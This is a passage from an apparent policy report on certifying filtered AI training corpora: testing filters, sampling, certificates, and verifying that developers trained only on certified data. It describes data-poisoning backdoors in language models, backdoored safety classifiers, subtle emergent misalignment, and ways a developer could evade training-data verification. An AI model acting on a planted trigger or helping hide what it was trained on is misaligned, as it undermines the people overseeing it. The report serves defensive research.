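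TraceGuard's recall was at least 90% on all 19 sets. It also removed 5.4% of the clean examples, which would be about 300 million images in a dataset the size of Re-LAION-5B. That loss is large but perhaps acceptable, since LAION's stricter version already leaves out 176 million.

The results for text are much worse. DCLM's classifier was almost four times as likely to keep a Poison Fountain document as an ordinary web page, so quality filtering could raise the share of poison in a corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also compares three sets of poison from published attacks with clean versions of the same material, and the shares that survived filtering never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. These filters were designed to find well-written text, which can include poison.

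A filter's high detection rate may result from a flaw in the test. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) examines poison in the document collections that AI systems search when answering questions. In many standard tests, every poisoned passage contains the target question word for word. A filter could get a near-perfect score by looking for the question, but it would fail as soon as an attacker left the question out. A steward testing its own filter should first check whether a similarly trivial feature, such as length, separates the poisoned documents from the clean ones.

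*Phantom Transfer* (2026) runs a tougher test of six defences, both when the defender knows only that poisoning is possible and when the defender knows exactly how the attack works and what it targets. A control that removes 10% of the examples at random shows whether a defence does better than simply shrinking the dataset. According to the researchers' own post, even the best-informed defences had little effect. The experiments concern fine-tuning, but a steward could test a pretraining filter in the same way, and should be wary of any filter tested only against attackers who knew nothing about it.

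### Training small models as a test

A steward could also train a small model on the corpus and look for strange behaviour. This works well for checking a filter that removes hazardous knowledge, because the steward knows which questions to ask. A steward looking for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, and a poisoned model can behave normally without it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and they almost never ran the attacker's command when the trigger was absent.

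Small models can also be less vulnerable than the model a developer plans to build. In the experiment where the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 92.7% of prompts, a 600-million-parameter model did so on only 13.1%. Souly and colleagues cite *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a study of fine-tuning by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, as showing that larger models are more susceptible.

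Training on only part of the corpus weakens the test further. If a steward trained a small model on a random 1% of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents, the sample would include only two or three of them. Souly and colleagues could not plant their backdoor even with 100 poisoned documents.

Small models are more useful once a steward suspects poisoning. If someone reports a group of pages that all contain the same odd phrase, the steward could train one model with all of those pages, instead of a small sample, and another without them, then prompt both with the phrase. A clear difference in their outputs would be good evidence of poisoning, though the lack of one would not prove that a larger model was safe.

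Because models are sensitive to even a few hundred documents, a steward could use this to its own advantage by planting harmless markers in its corpus to check later whether a developer had used it.

### Harmful data that passes a safety screen

Two recent experiments suggest that inspecting the training data more closely may not be enough. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which training data passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developer did not intend. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor once someone adds certain clean data.

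Both experiments used particular fine-tuning setups with small models and purpose-built datasets. Neither shows that the same thing would happen in a pretraining corpus with trillions of tokens of varied text. Still, the second result is a problem for certification, because even a steward's thorough test of a collection might not hold after a developer combined it with other data. A cautious certificate would cover only the exact mix that the steward tested.

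Attackers could also target the steward's filter. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of poisoned training examples could plant a backdoor in a classifier of the kind Anthropic developed to block dangerous conversations. The number needed did not grow with the size of the training set. A steward that trained its filter on labelled web pages would face a similar risk, because some of those pages might come from an attacker. A backdoored filter could pass documents containing the attacker's trigger while still doing well on ordinary tests. The steward should therefore collect the filter's training data separately and record who labelled each example.

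### One steward for many developers

A single steward could do several parts of this screening better than developers working separately. It could keep original crawl records for years, investigate suspicious domains once for everyone, and pay specialists to attack its own filter. It could also make hashes a condition of distribution, whereas Carlini and colleagues had to approach each dataset's maintainers, and only some adopted hashes. If a customer found poison, the steward could tell every other customer exactly which documents to remove.

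But any poison the steward missed would also reach every customer, so an attacker would need to fool only one filter to affect many models.

Developers already share much of their data, which weakens this objection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. A poisoned page in Common Crawl can therefore already reach all three. Separate filters would help if they were good at catching different kinds of poison, but the tests in *Anti-AI in the Wild* suggest that the usual filters hardly distinguish poison from clean text.

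A central steward would add a different danger, because a dishonest employee or an intruder could change the finished corpus after the last check. The steward's certificate would also make customers less likely to inspect the corpus themselves. Carlini and colleagues want dataset security that does "not assume a single root of trust", and they propose public logs of what each dataset contains, so that a compromised maintainer can't secretly give one customer a different version. A log would not help if the corpus was poisoned before the steward logged it, because every customer would receive the same poisoned files and every hash would match.

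A second organisation could reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of the crawl records and rerunning the filter. Any document in the finished corpus that did not appear in its results would need an explanation. The two organisations could also use different filters and keep only documents that pass both. If each filter wrongly removed 5% of harmless documents, and their mistakes were unrelated, the combined loss would be

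1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%

of the harmless documents. That seems a reasonable price for general web text, but perhaps not for small languages or specialist subjects with little text to spare.

The strongest argument for a central steward is record-keeping, because hashes and original copies prevent a known type of attack without anyone having to recognise poison. There is much less reason to rely on the steward to screen text until someone shows that a filter can catch realistic poison from an attacker who knows how the filter works. Developers would still need their own protections. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, for example by requiring human approval for risky commands. This can stop a harmful action even if nobody finds the document that caused it.

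## Testing and certifying a filtered corpus

No filter catches every hazardous or poisoned document, so a steward that certified a corpus as safe would be promising too much. It could truthfully certify that an exact set of files went through specific tests on a given date, with the measured error rates.

### What goes into a certificate

| Entry | Why a developer or regulator needs it |
| --- | --- |
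| A hash of the exact corpus version | Without it, someone could add files later and keep the certificate |
| The definition of the target, with borderline examples | Two stewards could both report 95% recall for very different targets |
| The filter's version and threshold | An auditor needs both to rerun the filter |
| The tests, including sample sizes and who chose the samples | "Experts reviewed the data" could mean 50 documents or 50,000 |
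| Recall and false-positive rate, with margins of error, for each language and type of document | A good average can hide a filter that fails on Turkish pages |
| An expiry date | Hazards, attacks and models change |
| Everything the steward did not test | Developers may otherwise assume that the tests covered it |

To identify the corpus, the steward can hash every file, list the hashes, and hash the list. Any edit changes the final hash, so even deleting a phone number on request means the corpus no longer matches its certificate. A deletion can't add a hazardous document, so the steward could reissue the certificate after checking that nothing else had changed, but added text would require new tests.

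A threshold only has meaning for a particular classifier. Chen and colleagues used 0.939 for their weapons filter, while *Deep Ignorance* used 0.0105 for its own. These numbers don't show which filter was stricter, so the steward also has to report measured error rates.

A certified corpus may later prove unsafe even if its files haven't changed. Virologists may discover that a technique they considered harmless is dangerous, and larger models may learn from fewer examples. If certificates expired after a year or two, the steward would have to reassess the corpus before anyone trained another model on it. Expiry would not affect models that developers had already trained.

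### Reading a random sample

The simplest test is to have experts read random documents from the filtered corpus. Suppose they read 30,000 and find nothing hazardous. If a share *p* of the corpus is hazardous, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ 30,000 = 0.01%

so the steward can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.01% of the documents are hazardous. In a corpus of 500 million, that still allows 50,000 hazardous documents. If the experts find even one, the limit rises to about 79,000. All of this assumes that they recognise a hazardous document when they read it.

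At five minutes per document, experts need 2,500 hours to read 30,000 documents, and halving the limit on remaining hazardous documents doubles the work. To show that no more than 250 remained, the experts would have to read 6 million documents without finding a hazardous one, which would take one person about 280 years of full-time work.

Poison is harder still, since 250 planted documents were enough for a simple backdoor in published experiments. A random sample of one million documents contains one in every 500, so the chance that it includes at least one of the 250 is

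1 − (1 − 1/500)²⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

and the reader would still have to notice something wrong with it.

Software can search the whole corpus if the steward knows what to look for. *Anti-AI in the Wild* searched for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had captured 36 such pages in two of its 2025 crawls, and the search found one of them among more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. A random sample of a million documents would have had about a 0.2% chance of including it.

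Random samples are much better at measuring common problems than at finding rare ones. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) describes a method that builds a vocabulary from the most frequent strings in a sample, then sorts them by type of content. It responds to the discovery that many of the longest Chinese tokens in OpenAI's GPT-4o were phrases associated with spam, pornography, gambling or scams. A phrase has to be common to get its own token, so this method could reveal heavy spam but would miss a virus protocol that appears only once.

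Whoever checks the corpus should also choose the sample, and only after the steward has published the hash. Otherwise the steward could clean up only the sample. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* describes a similar precaution for release records. Auditors first assemble the full set from several systems and cross-check it, then pick which releases to inspect.

### Sampling what the filter kept and what it removed

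The steward needs a sample of the kept documents to see what the filter missed, and a sample of the removed ones to see how much harmless text it discarded. Developers don't always report both. Chen and colleagues read some of the documents that their classifier had flagged and found that these matched the intended target. That is reassuring about false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the classifier missed any hazardous documents.

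A filter can also remove documents that should have been kept. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of a safety classifier that grades documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). The project counted level 3 and above as harmful. On a second grading, 85% of the documents at level 3 and 98% of those at level 4 received a lower grade. If the second grading is right, a steward who removed everything at level 3 and above would have wrongly removed most of the level 3 documents.

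That corpus, drawn from Olmo 3's training mix, contains some documents two to seven times. The steward should sample a corpus as it will be used in training, repeats included. Otherwise, the steward will count a missed protocol only once, even if the model trains on it seven times.

### Concentrating on risky documents

Experts can find more hazardous text in the same number of hours if they read the documents likely to contain it. Suppose a list of technical terms flags 42 million of the 500 million documents, or 8.4%, the share that the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist escalated. If experts read 30,000 of the flagged documents that survived the filter and find nothing hazardous, at most about 4,200 hazardous documents remain in the flagged group.

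This looks far better than 50,000, but the experts have read none of the other 458 million documents. If the corpus originally contained 500,000 hazardous documents and the term list picked out 98% of them, the other 10,000 would be outside the group. The steward should therefore spend some of its effort on testing the list.

Risk-weighted sampling works for hazardous text because a useful virus protocol has to use the vocabulary of virology. A poisoned document, however, can be about anything. If the steward knew that all 250 planted documents were among those 42 million, a sample of a million from that group would be more than 99% likely to include at least one. But an attacker who guessed that biology pages were sampled more heavily would plant the documents among recipes instead. Weighting by origin, such as by favoring recently sold domains and comment sections, would be harder to evade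 than weighting by topic, though some attackers would still succeed.

### Planting test documents

A steward can measure recall directly by hiding known hazardous documents in the raw corpus and counting how many the filter removes. If it removes 475 of 500, its recall on such documents is 95%, plus or minus about two percentage points. If 300 are hidden and it removes them all, the steward can be 95% confident that recall is at least 99%.

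In a similar test of Estuary-1, the invented corpus, virologists ran 500 hazardous pages through the classifier. Planting the pages at the start of the pipeline also tests text extraction and the term list, and can also reveal mistakes by the people running the system. The steward should record which step removed each page, because a language filter discarding a Turkish protocol would not show that the safety filter can detect hazardous text in Turkish.

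Auditors already use this idea elsewhere. Under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, auditors introduce artificial faults into a model's behaviour to see whether the company's monitoring detects them.

The result applies only to documents like the planted ones. Since synthetic test documents misled Chen and colleagues, a steward should have experts adapt real documents into several forms, such as a lecture transcript, a scanned PDF and a protocol quoted in a blog post. To test for poisoned data, it could plant documents from specialists hired to attack the filter. A hotline would have to run the equivalent test for illegal images.

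The steward should also log every document it plants and delete any that the filter missed before computing the final hash. Otherwise, the test will have contaminated the corpus.

### Comparing independent classifiers

A steward can use two classifiers that make different mistakes to estimate what both missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many in a second catch are marked.

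Suppose experts confirm 60,000 hazardous documents among those that classifier A flagged and 50,000 among those that B flagged, with 40,000 in both groups. B found two-thirds of A's documents. If B is equally good at finding the rest, its 50,000 are two-thirds of the total, which is

60,000 × 50,000 ÷ 40,000 = 75,000

Together they found 70,000, so about 5,000 escaped both.

The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes the classifiers err independently. If developers trained both on the same English papers, both could miss another 30,000 hazardous documents in Turkish, and the estimate would still be 75,000. A steward should usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

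Agreement between classifiers is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues added a list of hazardous names to their classifier and found no consistent improvement. They suggest that the classifier was already catching much of what the list would have found. This overlap could mean that little hazardous text remained, or that both methods missed the same hazardous text. Documents that only one classifier flags are more useful, because experts can read them to learn which classifier was right and retrain the other.

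### Training small models

The other tests count documents, but comparing a model trained on the filtered corpus with one trained on the unfiltered corpus measures what a model learns from the documents that remain. Chen and colleagues made their comparison fairer by drawing the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise, the filtered model might have learned less simply because it was trained on fewer examples.

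Small models may have learned too little for this test to detect a difference. On 1,000 questions with four options each, random guessing will usually score between 22% and 28%. If the unfiltered model scores 27%, the filtered model would score about the same whether the filter was excellent or useless. The steward should therefore train models of several sizes and report how the gap between filtered and unfiltered models changes, though that costs more and the steward would still have to guess the gap for the developer's full-sized model.

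A steward should also measure how much the filter reduces useful capabilities. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, so the steward should watch those scores most closely. Their mathematics results were noisy, with filtering improving scores at some thresholds and lowering them at others. The steward would need to repeat training runs before attributing a small drop to the filter.

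Small models are a poor test for unknown backdoors, so the certificate's entry on poisoned data should probably report the origin checks and the recall on planted attacks instead, and state that the training test does not cover backdoors.

### What existing certificates cover

A company could hold any of the main existing certificates and still train on the virus protocol, because they cover licences, record-keeping or management.

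Fairly Trained is a non-profit that certifies generative AI models whose developers have permission to use their training data. Ed Newton-Rex founded it after leaving Stability AI in 2023 over the company's use of copyrighted work. Its *Licensed Model Certification* accepts data that the developer owns, that a rights holder supplied under contract for training, that has a suitable open licence, or that is in the public domain worldwide. The same rules apply to any other model the developer uses, including one that generates synthetic data. Developers must also check the rights to their data and record what went into each training run. If the university put its virus protocol under a suitable open licence, it would qualify as training data.

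Applicants describe all this in a written submission, and Fairly Trained reviews it again each year. In *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, an early 2024 interview in Scientific American, Newton-Rex called the process largely "trust-based" and said his staff don't examine developers' systems. He considered this adequate for now because companies that train without licences are fairly open about it. That reasoning doesn't apply to safety filtering, because a developer with a poor filter will still say that it filters, and may well believe the filter works.

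The fee is also too low to pay for much inspection. A company with revenue above $10 million pays at most $6,500 in its first year, which would cover 2,500 hours of expert reading only if experts charged $2.60 an hour.

Fairly Trained began with nine certified companies, and its undated list now has 13 companies and models, mostly in music and audio. One is KL3M, a family of language models, although Newton-Rex had said in the interview that he knew of no large language model that could qualify. Bria, an image company that held a certificate in early 2024, is missing from the list without explanation. A steward's public register should keep expired and withdrawn certificates visible and explain what happened to them. This matters more when the certifier relies on companies' honesty. In its *FAQs*, Fairly Trained asks companies to report changes in their own data practices, though it can withdraw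 a certificate if it learns of a problem some other way.

The AI Alliance's Open Trusted Data Initiative catalogues datasets but doesn't issue safety certificates. The Alliance has published a draft specification with minimum criteria for openness, provenance and governance, so that users can tell whether a dataset's claimed licence and history are valid. It plans to evaluate each dataset as well as its card, but contributors may continue to host the files, which could then change undetected unless someone also records a hash.

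AI Alliance's *Open Trusted Data Catalog* is at an early stage, with 38 items and a "WIP" (work in progress) label. AI Alliance names Common Crawl and IBM among the contributors but lists the steering committee as "coming soon", and it is still building the software to check datasets' descriptions. The planned checks for missing licences and corrupted files would be useful groundwork, but a safety steward would have to add tests for hazardous text and poisoned data.

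ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving a system for managing AI (OECD, 2026). An auditor can check that a company has assigned responsibility for its data filter and reviews the filter regularly. But the standard sets no minimum recall, so a company could follow its procedures perfectly even if its filter misses most hazardous documents.

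Amazon Web Services received a certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. The company reports that a follow-up audit a year later produced no findings. Neither the certificate nor the audit result is evidence about the corpora used to train those models.

The number of certificate holders is uncertain. LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from the newly certified Malaysian company Aventra, puts it below 400 worldwide, but Aventra benefits from making the group sound exclusive. According to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, the annual count of management certificates includes this standard for the first time, which should eventually resolve the uncertainty.

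Two newer schemes address data more directly. The certification company SGS (2025) issued its first certificate for ISO/IEC 5259-3, a standard on managing data quality, to AI Clearing, which analyses infrastructure projects. HITRUST offers a security certification whose topics include dataset cleaning, data poisoning and compromised training data from outside suppliers. A steward could build on both schemes, but would still have to measure what its filter misses.

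### Showing that a filter works without showing what it found

Publishing the term list, the classifier and the removed documents would let anyone check the steward's work, but it would also help people looking for virus protocols find them.

The steward could also reveal the same list by accident. If it released Estuary-1 both before and after safety filtering, anyone could compare the two versions and find the 100,000 removed pages, most of them hazardous. Releasing only the finished corpus would hide those pages among the far larger number that ordinary quality filters discard. But if the code for those filters is public, someone could rerun it on Common Crawl's archive and find the removed pages by comparing the output with the released corpus.

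Publishing a separate hash for each removed page would also reveal which pages were removed, because anyone with a copy of the archive could hash every page and look for matches. A poisoner could also plant many versions of a page, then check a published corpus to see which ones passed the filter.

A steward could limit these risks by giving different people different levels of access.

| Who | What they can see |
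| --- | --- |
| Everyone | The certificate, a general definition of the target, and one combined hash of the filter's rules and the full list of removed documents |
| Accredited reviewers | The term list, the classifier, and samples of kept and removed documents, inside a secure system |
| A few subject specialists | The most dangerous removed documents, under supervision |

The combined hash commits the steward to its rules without revealing them. Reviewers who later receive the rules and the list can recompute the hash to confirm that neither has changed since the steward issued the certificate. They can then rerun the filter, draw their own samples and publish a signed finding on whether the stated error rates are accurate, without quoting any documents. If two reviewers reach different figures, the steward should publish both.

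Accreditation would have to cover subject knowledge, secure handling and independence from the steward. ISO/IEC 42006 is a partial precedent, since it sets requirements for the bodies that audit AI management systems (ISO, 2025). There are also technical precedents. OpenMined builds infrastructure for accessing data that organisations can't make public for privacy or security reasons, and health researchers already run code on records they never see.

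How much the steward should keep secret depends on what it removed. It should never publish personal data. It can often publish poisoned documents after removing them, so that other curators can delete their own copies. The attacker would learn that the steward had caught them, but that seems a minor drawback when the same pages may be in several other corpora.

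## Checking that a developer trained only on certified data

A certificate describes a set of files. A developer could download those files, train on something else and still advertise the certificate. To connect the certificate to a product, a steward has to verify three claims:

1. The developer trained the model on the certified corpus.
2. The developer trained it on nothing else.
3. The model that customers use is the one that the steward checked.

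The second claim, that the developer trained on nothing outside the certified corpus, matters most for safety because a developer could train on the whole corpus and then add the university's virus protocol. It is also the hardest to verify because the steward has to rule out the use of documents it may never have seen.

Chan and colleagues, who proposed the national data trust, suggest a method for each claim. They assume the developer has already agreed, for example by contract, to use only the trust's data.

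### Hidden markers

To check the first claim, the steward would plant secret pairs in the corpus before handing it over. Each pair would have an unusual input and a response that nobody would guess, such as a sentence about an imaginary lighthouse followed by a random eight-digit number. After training, the steward would give the model the inputs. A model that wasn't trained on the corpus would have about a one in 100 million chance of guessing any one number, so even a few correct answers would be strong evidence that the developer used the corpus.

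This is data poisoning put to good use. Chan and colleagues set four conditions for a marker:

- The developer cannot feasibly find it in the data.
- A model that goes through the corpus even once will probably give the secret response.
- A model that trained on other data almost never will.
- The markers do not noticeably harm the model's performance.

They are unsure whether any method meets all four. For text, they suggest choosing a phrase and replacing whatever follows it in the corpus with the secret response. For images, they would add copies of one picture with different captions that all contain the secret words.

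The first two conditions conflict. A model must be trained on a marker many times to learn it, but repetition makes the marker easier to find. Each marker might require a few hundred documents with varied wording, judging by the number that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a simple backdoor. A developer could also look for markers by comparing the corpus with Common Crawl's public archive and picking out text that appears only in the steward's version.

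Putting a different set of markers in each developer's copy would help the steward trace a leaked copy. But each copy would then have its own hash, and the steward would have to list every hash in the certificate.

Chan and colleagues also describe ways to evade the markers. Some training methods weaken the effect of planted data while modestly reducing performance. A developer that trained on a leaked copy has a reason to use them, though one that wants to pass the test does not. The more serious problem is that a developer could train on both the certified corpus, including its markers, and its own data. Chan and colleagues suggest checking whether the model performs better than expected for the amount of data it was supposedly trained on, but a better training method could have much the same effect as extra data.

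Hausenloy and colleagues want producers of dangerous documents to embed canary tokens, unique strings that mark what developers should leave out rather than what they may use. Producers would register each string with a regulator, which would tell developers privately which strings to look for. Developers would have to scan their data and exclude any document that contains one. This would help careful developers, but a dishonest one could delete the string and keep the document. It also wouldn't catch documents that never had a string, which include nearly everything already on the web.

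### Replaying parts of the training run

For the second claim, Chan and colleagues turn to proof-of-learning, a method other researchers developed to show who trained a model. During training, the developer periodically saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and records which data it used between them. The steward first tests whether the initial weights look random, since a developer could otherwise start from a model it had secretly trained on other data. The steward then repeats the training between some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and rejects the proof if a result differs too much from the developer's.

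Repeating every interval would mean repeating the whole training run. One published rule is to check the intervals in which the weights changed most, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no selection rule has a formal security guarantee. Developers may also refuse to show anyone their weights. The trust could run the checks itself and keep the weights confidential, or use outside verifiers legally bound to secrecy.

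Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, develop this into a fuller procedure that they call proof-of-training-data. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed. The seed determines both the model's initial weights and the order of the documents. Changing one bit of one document produces a completely different order, so the developer can't invent a matching dataset afterwards.
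2. The developer saves checkpoints during training, as most already do.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks the initial weights.
4. For each segment of training between two checkpoints, the verifier tests whether the model has just learned a random 1% of the documents that the developer lists for it.
5. The verifier also looks for sudden jumps in the weights or in the model's performance on documents held out of training.
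6. The verifier retrains any suspicious segments and a few random ones, then compares the results with the saved checkpoints. Small differences are normal because hardware doesn't repeat a calculation exactly.

Step 4 relies on a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in language models. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. They measure this with the loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts a text badly:

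memorisation of a document = average loss on held-out documents − loss on that document

If the developer's records are accurate, memorisation of a segment's documents peaks at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. This pattern was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training.

The memorisation tests are cheap. The verifier makes four sets of loss measurements, each on a number of documents equal to about 1% of the training data. Measuring the loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the cost is

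4 × 0.01 × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%

of the original run. This leaves out the retraining in step 6. The main experiment had 18 segments, so retraining just one would add about 5.6%. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce part of the run, which could be a serious obstacle if the developer uses its own chips.

Choi and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. It detected when a developer had joined the start of one training run to the end of another to hide what the second had learned. It also detected fake checkpoints made by averaging real ones. The memorisation test usually detected when the developer had skipped some of the documents it claimed to have used.

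Secretly added documents are harder to detect because the verifier can't test for memorisation of documents it doesn't know about. In one experiment, the researchers added code amounting to 5% of a single segment. The weights changed noticeably more than in other segments, and retraining confirmed that something was wrong. But the researchers concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, as would small additions such as a planted backdoor.

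A steward would often be looking for additions of this kind. In Estuary-1, the invented corpus, the safety filter removed 100,000 of 200 million pages. A developer that put them all back, spread evenly over the run, would add about 0.05% to each segment, a hundredth of the addition in the code experiment. Proof-of-training-data could probably detect a developer that trained on a different corpus, but not one that only restored the pages the steward had removed.

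### Matching the deployed model

If an independent cloud company runs the model for the developer, the third claim is fairly easy to check. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the cloud company a hash of the approved weights. The company would refuse to run any model whose weights don't match the hash and would notify the trust.

A developer with its own hardware could run a model other than the approved one. If the trust has a copy of the approved weights, it can send both models the same text, chosen to be unlike their training data, and compare the probabilities they assign to possible next words. Different models tend to respond differently to such text. Developers sometimes add noise to these probabilities to stop competitors copying their models, and a developer that does this would have to tell the trust how. If nobody outside the developer has the approved weights, Chan and colleagues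 see little that the trust can do.

Developers almost never release a model straight after pretraining. They fine-tune it and often compress it to make it cheaper to run, and both steps change the hash. The steward would therefore need a record of every step between the model it checked and the one customers use.

### Records signed by hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a hash of the loaded software when the program starts, and an outsider can check the signature. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the protection now extends to graphics processors, which perform most of the computation in training, and to the connections between them.

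A signature on the software doesn't identify the training data. To identify it, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, have the protected program hash each record as it reads it from disk. Training usually samples records at random, so they combine the hashes in a way that gives the same result in any order. The hardware then signs a statement containing hashes of the dataset, the settings and the finished model. A steward could compare the dataset's hash with the one in its certificate.

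This could provide much better evidence for the second claim than replaying a few segments. If the run starts from random weights and someone has inspected the training code, the signed statement covers every document that went into the model, because even one extra page would change the hash.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report that their method adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations. The slowdown is greater for simple passes over a large dataset. Calculating statistics on a collection of books took about 9.6 hours instead of 5.5 when the program read and hashed the books from disk. The team used a single graphics processor to train a model with 124 million parameters and to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion. Ai2 used up to 1,024 processors for the larger Olmo 3 model, so the method still needs to be shown to work at a much larger scale.

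The main weakness is physical tampering, because a developer that owns its data centre has all the access it needs. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Nvidia doesn't claim its protection can resist sophisticated tampering. Renting from a cloud company helps, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that users must then trust that company to guard the machines, as well as the chip makers.

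Older graphics processors have no protected area. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a workaround in which a small protected program on an ordinary processor recomputes a random part of the graphics processor's work. The workaround is meant to verify privacy protections during training, but a steward might be able to adapt it.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove something about its training run without revealing the data or the weights, and without anyone having to trust the hardware. The difficulty is the cost. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare earlier systems, including one called Kaizen that proves each step of training. Kaizen needs 882 seconds per step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. The GPT-2 model in the proof-of-training-data experiments took 18,000 steps, and at Kaizen's speed the proofs would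 take

18,000 × 882 seconds ≈ 184 days

even though GPT-2 is about 12 times larger than the model Kaizen was timed on.

Liang and colleagues avoid this by having the developer prove how well the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer first commits to the weights by publishing a value that fixes them without revealing them. An auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the model with those weights predicts them. The researchers estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. They timed the main operations on artificial data and added up the results, but did not produce a full proof for a working model.

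Their method doesn't show which data the developer used. A steward could still use it to test a secret model on hazardous questions, knowing that the developer couldn't swap in a safer model after seeing the questions. A low score would be useful evidence that filtering had worked, although a model could also score badly for other reasons.

*ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to datasets with signed descriptions, and a steward's certificate could serve as the signed description. It saves time by not proving every training step, so it seems better suited to showing that a developer used a certified corpus than to ruling out the use of other data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) and *VeriLoRA* (2025) focus on fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of a model, which leaves much less to prove.

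| Method | Largest model so far | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | 124 million parameters for a full run; 1 billion for tests on published checkpoints | Which data the developer used, except for small additions |
| Hardware attestation (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | 124 million for training; 8 billion for fine-tuning | Exactly which data the developer used, if nobody has tampered with the hardware |
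| Proof of each training step (Kaizen) | 10.1 million | That the developer used the stated data and method |
| Proof of a test result (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion, estimated from separate operations | How a fixed model performs on chosen texts |

Hardware attestation looks like the best prospect for large pretraining runs because it increases running time by a modest percentage, whereas proving every step is far too slow. But someone still has to demonstrate it on a cluster of hundreds of processors.

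### What outsiders can find without help

All of these methods need the developer's cooperation, but outsiders can sometimes learn about training data just by questioning a model, as Tu did in November (*Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, 2026).

Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, which biologists write as strings of letters. Well-known proteins appear in many papers, so a model might reproduce one without having trained on a protein database. Tu therefore chose 668 proteins from bacteria and similar microbes, in families with unknown functions and at most three papers each. He gave 22 models the beginning of each protein and asked for the next amino acids. As a control, he repeated the test with the letters shuffled.

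Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the correct amino acid in 54% of attempts with real proteins, but in only 9% with shuffled ones. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 34.9% and 7.5%. The gap was under 3 percentage points for every model from other developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 also did better than ProGen3-3B, the strongest open protein-specific model in the test.

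Two further results support the conclusion that the recent Claude models learned from many protein sequences. They did better on protein families with more known members, as specialised protein models do. They could also predict 56 proteins that became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and that had no close relatives among earlier proteins. The models must therefore have learned general patterns, not just memorised particular proteins.

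This is impressive detective work, but it leaves out most of what a steward would need to know. It doesn't identify the database, the number of sequences, or whether Anthropic used them in pretraining or later. The test proteins came from microbes, so the results don't show whether the training data included sequences from viruses that infect people. Training on proteins is also legitimate, and the test can't show whether Anthropic filtered the sequences first.

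A negative result would be even weaker evidence. The other models may have seen some protein sequences but too few to affect their predictions, and a developer could train a model to answer such questions badly. A model may also refuse to answer. Tu left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of the results because it refused 97% of the requests in one version of the test.

The method also depends on each position in a protein having one correct letter and on shuffling providing a fair control. Such a test would be much harder to design for the virus protocol, because a model that answers questions about growing the virus may have been trained on the protocol, a textbook or several harmless papers. A steward could use outside tests to decide which developers to investigate, but would need access to the developers' records to confirm what they trained on.

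### Data that a pretraining certificate leaves out

A certificate for a web corpus could be accurate even if the developer also trained on a huge protein database. Much of the other data used to train a model is legitimate too, so a steward can't simply forbid it.

| Data | Could a certificate cover it? | What the steward would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private user data, such as emails and chats | Partly | Permission to run its filter inside the company's systems |
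| Synthetic data | Yes, if the developer keeps it | The generated text and details of the model that produced it |
| Later fine-tuning data | Yes, for the developer's own fine-tuning | The dataset and a signed record of the run |
| Reinforcement learning | Partly | The tasks, the scoring method and samples of the model's attempts |
| Documents retrieved during use | Only for a fixed collection | A hash of the collection and a new check after every change |

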